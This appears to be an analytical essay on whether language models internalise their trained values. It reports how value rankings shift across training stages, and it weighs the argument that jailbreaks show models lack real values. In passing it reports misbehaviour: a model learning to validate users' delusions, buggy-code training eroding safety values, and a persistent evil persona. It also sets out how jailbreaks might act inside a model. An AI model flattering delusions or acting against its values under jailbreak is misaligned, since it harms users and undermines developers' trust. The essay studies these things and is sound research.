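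The ranking changed most when the model learned from example answers to instructions, and again during direct preference optimisation. It hardly changed during reinforcement learning, perhaps because those rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers. The example answers, which included data meant to teach safety, moved cautious values up the ranking. Preference optimisation then moved them back down, apparently unintentionally.

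Many of the 265 values moved together. Refusals could explain this more simply than the unity that Ngo describes. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the highest-scoring answers were often refusals, so a model that refused more would seem to gain many values at once. In a second test without refusals, the values still moved together, though less closely, so a broader trait like caution may explain some of the pattern.

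They then tried to predict the changes from the training data. For preference optimisation, they measured how far the average difference in activations between preferred and rejected answers pointed towards each value. For training on example answers, they compared the supplied answer with the one the model would have given. The predicted and actual changes were positively correlated for most models. When the data consisted of buggy code, activations predicted the decline in safety-related values moderately well, while text embeddings failed to predict it. What a model learns from an example therefore seems to depend on how it already represents that example. The researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive, partly because a general change in refusal could explain much of the predictions' success.

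They also point out that finding the most influential training examples doesn't explain a change. For example, Olmo learned to validate users' delusions during preference optimisation. The most influential example favoured compliance, but others favoured refusal, and the method can't explain why the examples favouring compliance had more effect.

### The argument from jailbreaks

According to one argument, no current language model has internalised the values its developers tried to give it. As far as anyone knows, the right text can make every current model act against those values, which is called jailbreaking. The argument's other premise is that text alone could not do this to a system that had internalised them.

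The argument is valid, but the second premise is too strong. People act against their values when others deceive or threaten them, when they are drunk, or after months in a cult, and we don't conclude that they never had values. The comparison also favors people, because nobody can question a person ten thousand times and wipe their memory after each attempt. Someone who could do that to you would probably find words that made you do something you despise.

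The comparison has limits. A person who gives in to temptation often hesitates, feels torn and regrets it later, while a jailbroken model may show none of this. Research that Beckmann and Butlin describe found that a model that has adopted an evil persona during a conversation is hard to return to its usual one. The same text may also work on every copy of a model, whereas a lie that fools one person often fails on the next. These differences suggest that models hold their values less firmly than most people do, but they don't show that models have none.

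How much a jailbreak tells us about a model's values also depends on what it does inside the model. It might keep the model from recognising that a request is harmful. The model would then resemble someone who has been tricked, and its values could be intact. Or the model might still evaluate the request as bad, but the jailbreak stops that evaluation from guiding its choice. This would resemble weakness of will, and models do sometimes choose one move when a probe on their activations ranks another higher. Or the jailbreak might change the evaluation itself, as the evil persona did in Gemma. Only this last case is direct evidence that the values belonged to a character and not to the model.

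Researchers could find out how common each case is by measuring, during successful jailbreaks, both whether the model recognises harm and how much it favours complying. If the model still recognised the harm and its preference for complying stayed low, it would be acting against an evaluation it still had. If that preference rose instead, the jailbreak would have changed what the model favours.
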